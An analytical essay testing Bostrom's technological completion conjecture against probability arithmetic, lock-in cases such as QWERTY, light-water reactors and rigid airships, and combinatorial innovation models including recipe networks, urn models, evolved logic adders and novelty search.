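# Why technological capabilities that nobody prioritises may still arrive: indirect routes and falling costs

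## What the claim says and what it assumes

The technological completion conjecture is roughly the hypothesis that if research goes on for long enough, people will gain every important ability that some technology could give them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed it in an essay on the far future of the human species, but it also bears on ordinary science policy. Governments, firms and foundations fund only a small part of the research that is possible. If the conjecture is right, the important abilities that the unfunded research would have produced will still arrive, but later.

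Bostrom (2009) claims in *The Future of Humanity* that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

Bostrom wanted the conjecture for forecasting. Predictions about technology often fail, but looking further ahead does not always make them harder. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet know that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, anyone who accepts the conjecture and expects research to continue can investigate what people will eventually be able to do by asking what is physically possible. To answer that question, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses computer simulation and derivation from known physical laws to study systems that nobody can build yet.

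Just after stating the conjecture, Bostrom writes that the short-term paths of research don't determine which important basic capabilities people eventually obtain. Funding can make some of them arrive sooner. The others still arrive, either by "some indirect technological route" or because better instruments and understanding have made the neglected direct route "so easy that even a tiny effort will succeed". The direct route still requires somebody to make that effort. Bostrom gives both mechanisms in a single sentence and supports them only with a picture in a footnote, without case histories or data.

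### The terms

A *capability* is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, defined by its result and not by the device used. A *technology* is a particular means to a capability, such as the jet airliner, and includes the know-how that people can pass on. Bostrom uses the word broadly, for all the useful information that a culture can transmit, including language and double-entry bookkeeping. Strictly speaking, he adds, a tractor embodies technology, and the technology itself is the knowledge of how to make tractors. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it would be just as true if nobody had ever built a jet and very fast airships made the crossing instead.

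A *neglected capability* is one that is possible but that researchers put little or no effort into. The *direct route* to a capability is research aimed at the capability itself, using the technology people first thought of for it. An *indirect route* is work done for other purposes, or a different technology that achieves the same result. For example, the direct route to heating a plate of food in two minutes would be for a stove maker to try to build a faster stove. The microwave oven provided this capability by an indirect route. Engineers had developed the magnetron, the tube that generates the oven's microwaves, for wartime radar, and in 1945 Percy Spencer of the American firm Raytheon noticed that it also warmed food.

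People have *attained* a capability once someone has demonstrated it, whether or not anybody goes on to use it. Spencer's first experiments count, although a generation passed before ordinary kitchens had microwave ovens. Supersonic passenger flight also counts, although it is no longer in use. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. This is not evidence against the conjecture, because Bostrom states that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all.

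This makes the conjecture easier to satisfy than it first sounds. It also means that whether a case supports the conjecture depends heavily on how one describes the capability. Airliners have carried a hundred people faster than sound, but nobody has managed the different capability of doing so at fares that repay the cost of developing the aircraft. Anyone testing the conjecture against history has to fix the description beforehand, because otherwise almost any case will count as a success under one wording and a failure under another.

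The conjecture concerns what becomes possible and leaves open how a society uses it. It therefore differs from technological determinism, the view that technology fixes the shape of society. Bostrom also accepts that culture, economics and individual people can shape technological development. He writes that in a re-run of history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all.

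### How it could be false

Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not a tautology and could fail in two ways. A capability might be possible, in that physical law and material constraints allow the technology for it, but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

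These failures would affect the remark about funding differently. If sending people to another star is possible on paper but will always be too hard in practice, the conjecture is false. Research priorities would still make no difference to the final list of capabilities, since no choice of priorities could have added star travel to it. A capability that people could have developed but never did would be a problem for the remark, because different funding might have produced it. A defender of the remark therefore doesn't need the whole conjecture. She can grant that some capabilities are out of reach, but she must show that neglect alone never keeps people from developing a reachable one. Bostrom's reasons for thinking it never does are the indirect route and the falling cost of the direct route.

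If research came to an end, that would not refute the conjecture either, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. One can believe the conjecture and also believe that research will stop before the work is complete, which Bostrom treats as a separate position.

He first states a weaker version, that if technological development "continues on a broad front", one might expect people to obtain *most* of the important basic capabilities in the long run. He calls the conjecture a bolder version of this idea. It says people will obtain all of these capabilities, and it requires only that research not cease. Research that carried on in three or four fields and died out everywhere else would meet that condition, but it would hardly be continuing on a broad front.

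Changing "all" to "most" greatly weakens the claim about neglected capabilities. If researchers pursue ninety of a hundred important capabilities, attain all ninety, and never attain the ten they ignored, "most" is true even though no neglected capability ever arrived. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it supports the remark about funding only if we also assume that the exceptions are not concentrated among the capabilities nobody worked on, which seems to be where we would expect to find them.

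The conjecture also has no deadline. In a second, shorter essay published under the same title in 2009, Bostrom asks those who doubt that technology will transform human nature whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale, and whether they would rule it out over ten thousand years as well as over fifty. That is a fair question to put to a sceptic, but without a deadline, no amount of waiting can refute the conjecture. Evidence can still bear on the mechanisms, by showing whether neglected capabilities have tended to arrive by indirect routes and whether neglected routes do get cheaper.

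### Later wordings

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, repeats the conjecture word for word but puts it to another use. He observes that scientists who face a funding cut often call it futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. Bostrom grants the conjecture for the sake of argument but replies that futility does not follow. Research might cease, and even if it does not, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He leaves out the indirect route and the tiny effort. He also introduces the conjecture with a looser but more demanding gloss, that "all relevant technologies will eventually be developed". If three technologies would each deliver a capability, the conjecture requires only one of them to be developed, while the gloss requires all three if all are relevant.

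A talk from the same year, transcribed as *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), also shifts from capabilities to technologies. In it, Bostrom says that people will develop all possible "general useful technologies" unless civilisation collapses. This exception is also narrower than the original one. A civilisation could give up research without collapsing, and the 2009 essay describes a very stable political order that preserves its status quo in complete stasis. Such a world would be a counterexample to the spoken wording but not to the original, because it does not meet the original's condition. Bostrom made the remark as an aside in a talk he introduced as work in progress, so one should probably not rely on it too heavily.

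The claim changed more in *Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The entry's first version kept Bostrom's phrase "important basic capabilities". A later edit replaced this with all possible technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, and the version following a March 2023 edit reads "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics".

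Without "important" and "basic", the wiki's version of the claim covers things that nobody will ever have a reason to do. Physics permits a machine that plays the Portuguese national anthem backwards on 411 bicycle bells. Someone may build it, but there is no reason to be confident of that, and there are endless similar examples. Some even exclude each other. People could burn the last of the world's coal to heat Paris or to heat London, but they couldn't demonstrate both, so the wiki's version is false if read literally.

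Bostrom's original conjecture covers only "important" and "basic" capabilities. Limiting it to important ones makes it more plausible, because if a capability matters to people, somebody will probably want it enough to make the effort once only a small effort is needed. Bostrom does not define either adjective where he states the conjecture, which gives a defender some room to dismiss an awkward case as unimportant, but a vague restriction still seems better than none.

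The wiki entry omits two smaller qualifications. Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws *and material constraints*, which would exclude a structure that needs more of some rare element than people could ever gather. The entry mentions only physics. Bostrom also requires that research not "effectively" cease, while the entry requires only that it not cease, so a handful of hobbyists would be enough to meet its condition.

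### Sand in a box

In a footnote, Bostrom compares all the basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide to a box with a large but finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where we pour the sand determines where the piles rise and how fast, but the whole box eventually fills if we keep pouring. A box of volume *V* that receives *r* litres of sand a year is full after *V*/*r* years, wherever we pour. In this analogy, priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not the date when the last one does.

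The picture is persuasive because everyone knows how sand behaves. Whether research behaves like sand is the thing in dispute.

The claim first assumes that the number of capabilities to be developed is finite. If it were infinite, research could continue forever without reaching a particular one. Restricting the claim to important basic capabilities helps, because it excludes countless minor inventions like the bicycle bell. But people's idea of what is important changes. Nobody in 1800 needed a way to keep intruders out of a computer. If the list of important capabilities grows faster than research can work through it, research may never reach some of them.

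The claim also assumes that the sand slides. Once a pile is steep enough, grains roll off it to lower ground, so the corners fill even where nobody pours. Both of Bostrom's mechanisms are forms of sliding. With an indirect route, sand from a neighbouring pile spills into the empty corner. With a cheapened direct route, the general level has risen so far that a few more grains fill the corner. In research, the sliding could come from people leaving a field when little remains to find in it, and from results in one field proving useful in another. Neither is guaranteed, since a field may go on drawing money long after its returns have dwindled, and some results may be of no use to neighbouring fields.

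Advances in other technologies would not lead to a capability whose own technology shared no parts, tools or skills with any other. They might also not lead to a capability that people had deliberately decided not to develop.

The *V*/*r* calculation also assumes that every grain takes up the same space. If discoveries get harder, so that each grain is half the size of the one before, the total volume is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times that of the first grain. That sum never exceeds 2, so a box with room for ten full-sized grains never gets more than a fifth full. But the grains don't have to be equal for the box to fill. If the second grain is half the size of the first, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and the box does fill, though it takes 12,367 grains instead of ten. So rising difficulty may prevent completion or only delay it greatly, depending on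 how steeply the difficulty rises.

The last assumption, which is written into the conjecture itself, is that research does not stop. This condition is more demanding than it looks, because research has to continue until the box is full, and the time this takes, *V*/*r*, could be very long. If research ends early, the capabilities nobody prioritised are the most likely to be missing.

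## When several technologies can deliver the same capability

The simplest indirect route to a capability is a different technology that also delivers it. If four technologies could each deliver the capability, it fails to arrive only if all four fail.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* technologies could each deliver a capability, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of their separate chances of failure, which gives:

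P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If four routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The capability therefore has a 76% chance of arriving, even though each route will probably fail. With ten such routes, that chance rises to 97%.

Now suppose that all four routes need the same discovery, such as a new material, which researchers have a 50% chance of making. If they make it, each route has a 60% chance of working. If they don't, none can work. Each route still has a 30% chance overall (0.5 × 0.6), so an expert assessing the routes one at a time would give the same four numbers as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%. Adding more routes would hardly help, because the total can't exceed the 50% chance of making the discovery.

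The two cases also differ in how much failures should lower our expectations for the remaining routes. If three independent routes fail, the fourth still has a 30% chance of working. But if all four depend on the same discovery, three failures reduce the chance that the discovery is available from 50% to 6%, and the chance that the fourth route works to under 4%.

Neglect can make the routes likely to fail together. If nobody wants the result, nobody will work on any of the four technologies to get it, so it can arrive only through a technology that people develop for some other reason.

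Somebody also has to notice that a route exists. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s but never built it. Relays, switches worked by an electric current, already existed, and telegraph companies used them widely in the 1840s. Freitas and Merkle think that a relay computer would have been fairly easy to build, but nobody looked systematically for alternatives to Babbage's brass gears. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable relay computer in Berlin in 1941, about a century later than one might have been built.

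### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler forecast the *assembler*, a molecular machine that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern under programmed control. He described one path in detail. Biochemists could already write DNA sequences and have cells turn them into proteins. He expected them to learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes and join up as simple machines. Those machines would then build a second generation, including assemblers, from tougher materials such as ceramic and diamond.

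Drexler thought assemblers were "almost inevitable" unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls intervened, and he expected them within ten to fifty years. His main reason was that each step on the path would bring the next within reach and pay for itself. He also briefly noted that other paths seemed possible. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a later book he wrote with two co-authors, expands on this point. It claims that researchers could develop molecular nanotechnology in several basically different ways, each with further alternatives.

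Freitas and Merkle write that Drexler's technical work had offered several solutions to every basic design problem, and that when there are many possible solutions it is "almost certain that at least one of them will work".

That may be true of each problem, but an assembler needs a solution to every problem. If there are ten problems, and each has four independent solutions with a 30% chance of working, each problem has a 76% chance of being solved, but the chance of solving all ten is only about 6%. The argument still holds if the chance of solving each problem is high enough, since 99% on each gives about 90% overall. But the solutions also have to fit together in one machine, and Freitas and Merkle admit that nobody had produced a complete design by 2004.

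The paths to the assembler differ mostly in their early stages. They can start from proteins, DNA, synthetic chemistry or microscopes whose tips push single atoms, but they all end with a machine that holds a reactive molecule and bonds it in exactly the right place. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that no such machine could work, because its "fingers" would be too fat for the space available and would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the protein-making machines in living cells, assemble molecules without such fingers. But if Smalley was right, every path would fail, which makes this look more like the 49% case than the 76% one.

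Forty years on, the first steps of Drexler's path have gone well. In 1986 he reported that the best programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold did this for many proteins in 2020, with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement, and biochemists now routinely design new proteins from scratch. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler by any path, but Drexler's fifty years run until 2036, so his forecast hasn't failed yet. Early progress on several paths without a finished assembler would be expected if the obstacle lay in the stage that all the paths share, but also if hardly anybody had tried. Freitas and Merkle complained that nobody had set up the coordinated team that a full design would need.

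### Paths to superintelligence

Bostrom uses the argument in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition describes a capability rather than a technology, because it doesn't specify how the intellect works. He considers five routes: artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer); biological enhancement of people, for example by genetic selection; links between brains and computers; and better networks and organisations. He concludes that having several paths should make us more confident of reaching superintelligence, since an obstacle on one path leaves the others open.

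By Bostrom's own account, though, the five routes are closely linked. Emulation needs powerful computers and software that can trace nerve cells through stacks of images, and creating that software is itself a problem in AI. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he writes that before attempts at emulation succeeded, they would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of its workings from the brain. He thinks a brain implant could greatly raise a healthy person's intelligence only if it did most of the thinking itself, in which case the surgery would be unnecessary. If the internet ever became a single intelligence, he expects this would happen through people building better software agents. Genetic enhancement is the most distinct route, but he expects the smarter people it produced to speed up computer science.

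So the other four routes all feed into AI to some extent. This is different from routes depending on the same discovery, which may never come. When work on emulation helps AI, it makes both AI and superintelligence more likely. But if emulation would mostly matter by helping AI, we shouldn't also count it in the formula as a full route of its own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). He saw a continuum between learning useful principles from brains and copying them in detail, and thought emulation itself somewhat unlikely because what people learned while working towards it would speed up AI instead.

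The formula's inputs are also uncertain. Grace's post describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence included whole brain emulation in their answers, but no respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors did.

Since 2014, AI has advanced much further than the other routes. AI systems now do professional work in programming and mathematics, while the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain published by 2024 was that of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. AI's lead is only weak evidence for or against the many-paths argument, because AI was not a neglected route and we can't know whether the others would have succeeded without it.

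### Lock-in

In both arguments, a technology that falls behind remains available if the leader fails. Some economists think an early lead can shut out other technologies, even better ones. They call this *lock-in*.

The standard model comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, buyers choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment and keeps it.

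Suppose that each buyer initially values one of two technologies, A or B, 10 points more than the other, and that each sale of a technology adds 1 point to its value for later buyers. At first everybody buys their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each sale, as if decided by a coin toss. But once B is more than 10 sales ahead, even the people who prefer A do better with B, so everyone buys B from then on and A never recovers. The same can happen the other way round. On average, one technology or the other takes the whole market after 121 sales. More generally, if the initial preference is worth *g* points and each sale adds *r*, people abandon their favourite once its rival leads by more than *g*/*r* sales.

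The better technology may not win. Suppose that all buyers have the same tastes, that A is worth 10 points at the start and gains 1 with each sale, and that B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses A too. After a hundred sales A is worth 110, while B is still worth 8 because nobody has bought it. If those hundred buyers had chosen B, it would be worth 308. A subsidy of 3 points for the first buyer would have led that buyer and all later ones to choose B, but after a hundred sales of A, it would take a subsidy of more than 102 points to sell B even once.

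Arthur's result depends on the improvements continuing. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. He also suggests a real example, in which petrol cars overtook steam cars in America after one or two petrol designs gained a temporary advantage between 1896 and 1898. He cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that steam, with equal development, might have been as good or better.

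Robin Cowan applied the idea to nuclear power in a 1990 article in the *Journal of Economic History*. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to carry heat away from the core. Cowan argued that many people considered this design inferior to alternatives such as gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors. In his account, light water won largely because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines and paid to develop it. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian reactors appeared, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready. The history fits Arthur's model well, but it's much harder to show that another design would have been better, because none has had as much money and experience behind it.

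### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the type bars of his machine would jam less often. Later machines didn't have this problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY and employers had bought machines that used it. In 1932 August Dvorak designed a keyboard that was supposedly faster (Arthur repeats a reported figure of 35%), but hardly anyone switched.

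The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in a 1985 article. He argued that typists wanted to learn the keyboard most offices had, offices wanted the keyboard most typists knew, and retraining was expensive. As evidence that people had passed up a better keyboard, he cited US Navy experiments in which the gain from switching to Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

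Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990. They judged the Navy study badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, who served in the Navy at the time and held the patent on his keyboard, was involved in it. They gave more weight to a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak. The typists needed over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave further training to them and to a group that had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved more.

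The critics also want a stricter definition of lock-in. In a sceptical essay on path dependence at FindLaw, a legal reference site, something counts as lock-in only if a superior alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. QWERTY probably doesn't meet that definition, since the evidence that Dvorak is much better is weak. But the definition also excludes the case that matters most for neglected technologies, where an alternative would have been better if somebody had developed it, but no one knows this because nobody did.

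### Does lock-in shut out capabilities?

A defender of Bostrom can grant all of this and reply that lock-in shuts out technologies, not capabilities. People can type even though the Dvorak keyboard lost, and they can drive even though steam cars lost. Arthur's model supports this reply because he defines competing technologies as different ways of serving the same purpose, so the purpose is served whichever one wins. If A and B each have an even chance of winning, the formula for independent routes gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but the true figure is 100% because one loses only when the other wins.

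The rigid airship is a good test of this reply because it disappeared almost completely. Rigid airships had a metal frame around bags of lifting gas, and they carried paying passengers across the Atlantic before aeroplanes did. The *Graf Zeppelin* first did so in 1928, and in 1936 the *Hindenburg* made a season of crossings that took two to three days each. The *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and Germany scrapped its last two rigid airships in 1940. By then Pan American's flying boats were taking passengers across in about a day, and from 1958 jets did it in well under half that time. Nobody flew another large rigid airship until the 2020s, when the American company LTA Research built one. During the eighty years without them, people could still cross an ocean by air, and aeroplanes let them do it in a day, which airships never had.

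So the reply holds for ocean crossings, but only because we described the capability broadly. Sailing ships, steamers, airships and aeroplanes can all carry people across the Atlantic. If we specify crossing by air, only airships and aeroplanes qualify. If we add "in a day", only aeroplanes do. If we instead specify crossing by air in a vehicle that floats on gas inside a metal frame, only the rigid airship qualifies, and that capability vanished in 1940. Adding enough conditions reduces any capability to a single route. The formula then has one term, so losing the technology means losing the capability.

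We could also describe every capability so broadly that lock-in could never matter. For example, if the capability is "getting about", people could already do it by walking, before they invented anything.

One sensible rule is to include a condition only if somebody could want it met without caring what kind of device meets it. Travellers want speed, safety and low fares whatever carries them, but hardly any want a gas-filled metal frame for its own sake. The rule works fairly well for the keyboard. Typists could want Dvorak to get words down faster, but other technologies also provide that. Court reporters take down more than 200 words a minute on stenotype machines, which let them press several keys at once, and anyone can now dictate to a computer.

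The rule's answer for reactors is less favourable to the defender. Light water wins if the capability is described as "electricity from nuclear fission", but gas-cooled reactors can supply much hotter heat, which is useful to the chemical industry. The defender can point out that engineers have attained this capability too, even though industry has made little use of it. An experimental gas-cooled reactor at Jülich in Germany reached 950°C in the 1970s. She can't say the same about price. Buyers of electricity care what it costs, and if a fully developed gas-cooled reactor would have been much cheaper than a light-water one, lock-in has so far kept cheaper nuclear power from them.

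Airships also promised to deliver very heavy loads to places with no runway, road or harbour, which aeroplanes still can't do. In the 1990s a German company, CargoLifter, set out to build an airship that could carry 160 tonnes to such places, but it became insolvent in 2002 without having built one. The largest helicopters carry about 20 tonnes. A mining company that needed to move a heavy turbine might well want this capability, and wouldn't care what sort of aircraft provided it. It could often build a road or send the turbine in pieces instead. But nobody has yet flown such a heavy load to such a place, and no technology other than the airship looks close to doing it.

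## How parts made for other purposes add up to a neglected capability

Even if only one technology can deliver a capability, people may develop most of what it needs while working on other things, because different technologies often need the same parts. For example, Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, trace radio broadcasting back to an amplifier that engineers built in 1912 around the triode, an early vacuum tube. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and the two helped make possible the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Engineers then combined these with other standard circuits to make transmitters and receivers. Telephone companies wanted amplifiers for long-distance calls, so they had a reason to develop them even if nobody ever used them for broadcasting.

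A *shared component* is a part, material, tool or skill that several technologies need. If every component of a neglected capability is shared, work on other technologies can supply them all, and the only remaining step will be to combine them.

### Ingredients and recipes

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, built a simple model of this process. The model has a fixed list of *components*, which can be objects, skills or routines, and fixed recipes that list the components needed for each *product*. An innovator starts with no components and adds one new kind at each step. She can make a product once she has every component it needs, and she never runs out of any component she has. The *usefulness* of a component is the number of products she can currently make that contain it.

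In one of their data sets, Fink and colleagues treated 381 cooking ingredients as components and 56,498 real recipes as products. They then removed two thirds of the ingredients, leaving the 127 that run alphabetically from almond to fenugreek. With only these ingredients, which don't include onions or tomatoes, a cook can make 597 recipes, or about 1% of the total.

The loss is so large because a recipe needs all of its ingredients. With a third of the ingredients left, about a third of the one-ingredient recipes survive, but only about a ninth of the two-ingredient recipes. Each further ingredient cuts the share by roughly another factor of three, so long recipes almost disappear. In the full kitchen, 7,950 recipes contain cayenne, averaging 10.6 ingredients. Only 43 survive in the small kitchen, averaging fewer than four. Cocoa recipes tend to be shorter, and 89 of 4,801 survive. So cocoa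 is more useful than cayenne in the small kitchen and less useful in the full one.

A component can therefore look unimportant because the things it combines with don't exist yet. Fink and colleagues tried to predict the change from the small kitchen alone. When the number of ingredients triples, a cook should be able to make about three times as many two-ingredient recipes containing cayenne, nine times as many three-ingredient ones, and so on. This method predicted 3,569 cayenne recipes and 1,485 cocoa recipes in the full kitchen. It correctly put cayenne ahead, but both figures were less than half the true ones. The cayenne forecast also depended heavily on a single eight-ingredient recipe, which contributed 2,187 of the 3,569.

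### Why complex products come late

A simplified rule captures most of this. Suppose that a random share *f* of all parts exists, and that a product needs *s* of them. The first part it needs exists with chance *f*, and so does the second, and so on, so the chance that they all exist is *f* multiplied by itself *s* times, or *f*ˢ. (The exact chance is slightly lower. If 50 of 100 parts exist and the first one we need is among them, the chance for the second is 49 in 99. With hundreds of parts and a short recipe, the difference is small.)

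| Parts the product needs | Half of all parts exist | Nine tenths exist | 99% exist | All exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 4% | 74% | 100% |

Nearly two thirds of ten-part products become possible only while the last tenth of the parts is arriving. If the parts arrived steadily over a century, a one-part product would have an even chance of being possible by year 50, and a ten-part product by year 93.

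So the absence of a complex capability is only weak evidence that neglect will keep it away for good. Halfway through that century, 999 out of every 1,000 ten-part products were still impossible, but fifty years later people could make all of them. A historian at the halfway point would have been wrong to conclude that people never get such things without aiming at them. But nobody knows what share of all possible parts we have now, so a defender of Bostrom could also use this argument to excuse almost any absence.

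When nine tenths of the parts exist, another 39% of ten-part products lack exactly one part. Completing these products would require developing only the missing part rather than the whole technology.

Complex products arrive sooner when their parts have substitutes, because an assembler needs only one version of each part. If a product needs ten parts and each version has an independent 50% chance of existing, having two interchangeable versions of every part instead of one raises the chance that all ten are available from 0.1% to 5.6%.

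But real parts do not arrive at random, because people develop the ones they have a use for. A capability may also draw most of its parts from a single field. If that field is neglected, the capability could lack nearly all of its parts even when most parts in general exist. The relevant *f* is therefore the share of the parts needed for this capability that already exist.

### Different orders, same ending

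Fink and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next component. A short-sighted innovator picks the component that lets her make the most products now. A far-sighted one picks the component that will be most useful once she has all the others. For comparison, they also added components in alphabetical order, which ignores usefulness.

Both strategies did better than choosing parts in alphabetical order. With the recipes, the short-sighted cook could at first make about twice as many dishes as the far-sighted cook, but later the far-sighted cook could make twice as many. The gap was wider for 1,158 software products built with 993 development tools, where the short-sighted strategy led by about ten to one before falling behind. The strategies hardly differed for 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, because the letters most useful when you have only a few are nearly the same as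 those most useful when you have all of them.

All three cooks finish with the same 381 ingredients and 56,498 recipes. This matches Bostrom's remark about funding, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the result follows from the assumption that every cook eventually gets and keeps every ingredient. A cook who never got cayenne would miss 7,950 recipes, or 14% of the total, even if she collected every other ingredient.

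The second half of that assumption, that people keep what they acquire, may also fail. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models inventions that become harder to combine as they age. If old inventions remain available, even when rarely used, the number of inventions can grow explosively. If they drop out of use on a fixed timescale, growth eventually slows to a steady rate, because inventors have only recent ones to work with. The model counts inventions but doesn't follow particular capabilities, so it can't show which would be lost. But if people forget how to make one part before they learn to make another, they may never have all ten at once.

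### When the list keeps growing

The cooks also have a complete list of ingredients from the start. In technology, people often can't begin on one thing until they have another, as with radio transmitters and the oscillator. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term *adjacent possible* for everything one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible changes as people explore it.

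Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. They draw a ball at random and put it back with some extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has not been drawn before, they also add several balls in colours not yet in the urn. If they add enough extra balls of the drawn colour each time, new colours keep appearing but at a slowing rate, much as new words do in a long text. If the urn has a fixed set of colours, new ones eventually run out.

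In the urn, a neglected possibility is a single ball whose colour has never come up. Suppose each draw adds about ten balls. The ball is certain to come up eventually, but if it hasn't by the thousandth draw, it has only about an even chance of doing so by the millionth. If the number of balls instead equals the square of the number of draws, a ball that hasn't come up by the thousandth draw has only about a 0.1% chance of ever coming up. So a growing list of possibilities can either delay a neglected capability or almost rule it out, depending on how fast the list grows.

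Software offers some evidence of how quickly new parts and new combinations appear. Programmers build much of their work from libraries, or ready-made pieces of code. Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, looked for libraries in millions of posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In all 12 programming languages they studied, new libraries appeared ever more slowly as posts accumulated, but new pairs of libraries kept appearing at a steady rate. They report that an earlier study found the same pattern in over 200 years of US patents.

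This suggests that people keep finding new combinations long after the supply of new parts has slowed, as the indirect route requires. It doesn't show that they will find any particular combination. A thousand libraries can form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand can form about two million, so people could keep trying new pairs at a steady rate and still leave most untried.

### Evolving an adder

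Arthur and Polak simulated a search in which, unlike in the kitchen, the recipes were unknown. The technologies were logic circuits, which turn one pattern of 0s and 1s into another. The simulation started with one component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both its inputs are 1. They also supplied a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. At each step the computer wired together up to 12 existing circuits at random and tested the result. If the new circuit met a need better or more cheaply than earlier ones, the computer kept it as a component for later steps.

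Within 250,000 steps, the simulation had produced circuits that could add two four-bit numbers (0 to 15). When Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs down to those they thought would help with addition, the simulation found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. A blind search would have had practically no chance of finding one, because there are more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions with an eight-bit adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs.

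They then removed one intermediate need from the shorter list: the full adder, which adds two bits and a third bit carried over from the previous column. Without it, the simulation didn't find even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

The number of possible functions helps explain why. A full adder has three inputs and two outputs, and there are 65,536 functions of that size. A two-bit adder has four inputs and three outputs, which allows about 281 trillion. If each step tested one function chosen at random, finding the two-bit adder would take about 281 million runs of a million steps each. The actual odds are different because random wiring produces some functions far more often than others.

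This shows how long a capability can be delayed when nobody wants the intermediate steps for their own sake. Because the completion conjecture has no deadline, a defender can still say that the adder would have arrived eventually. The intermediate steps also have to be relevant. When Arthur and Polak replaced the useful intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the simulation did worse.

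The adders were not completely neglected, either. The computer wired circuits at random, but it checked each one against the adders on the list and kept near misses. One circuit got the two higher digits of a two-bit sum right and the lowest digit wrong, and the computer later built a correct two-bit adder from it. The computer would probably have discarded that circuit if the list had not included a two-bit adder.

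### Finding the goal by ignoring it

Keeping whatever comes closest to the goal can also lead a search astray. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In each run, the computer tested many networks and bred new ones from those with the highest scores. In the direct version, a network scored well if its robot finished close to the goal. In the other, called *novelty search*, it scored well if its robot finished far from where other robots had finished, regardless of how close that was to the goal.

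The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. Direct pursuit of the goal gave a high score to a robot in one of these dead ends, even though the robot had to move further from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, while direct pursuit solved it in only 3. Choosing networks at random solved it in 4, so random choice alone doesn't explain novelty search's success. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and direct pursuit about 56,000.

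This goes further than Bostrom's claim, because in the harder maze ignoring the goal made success far more likely.

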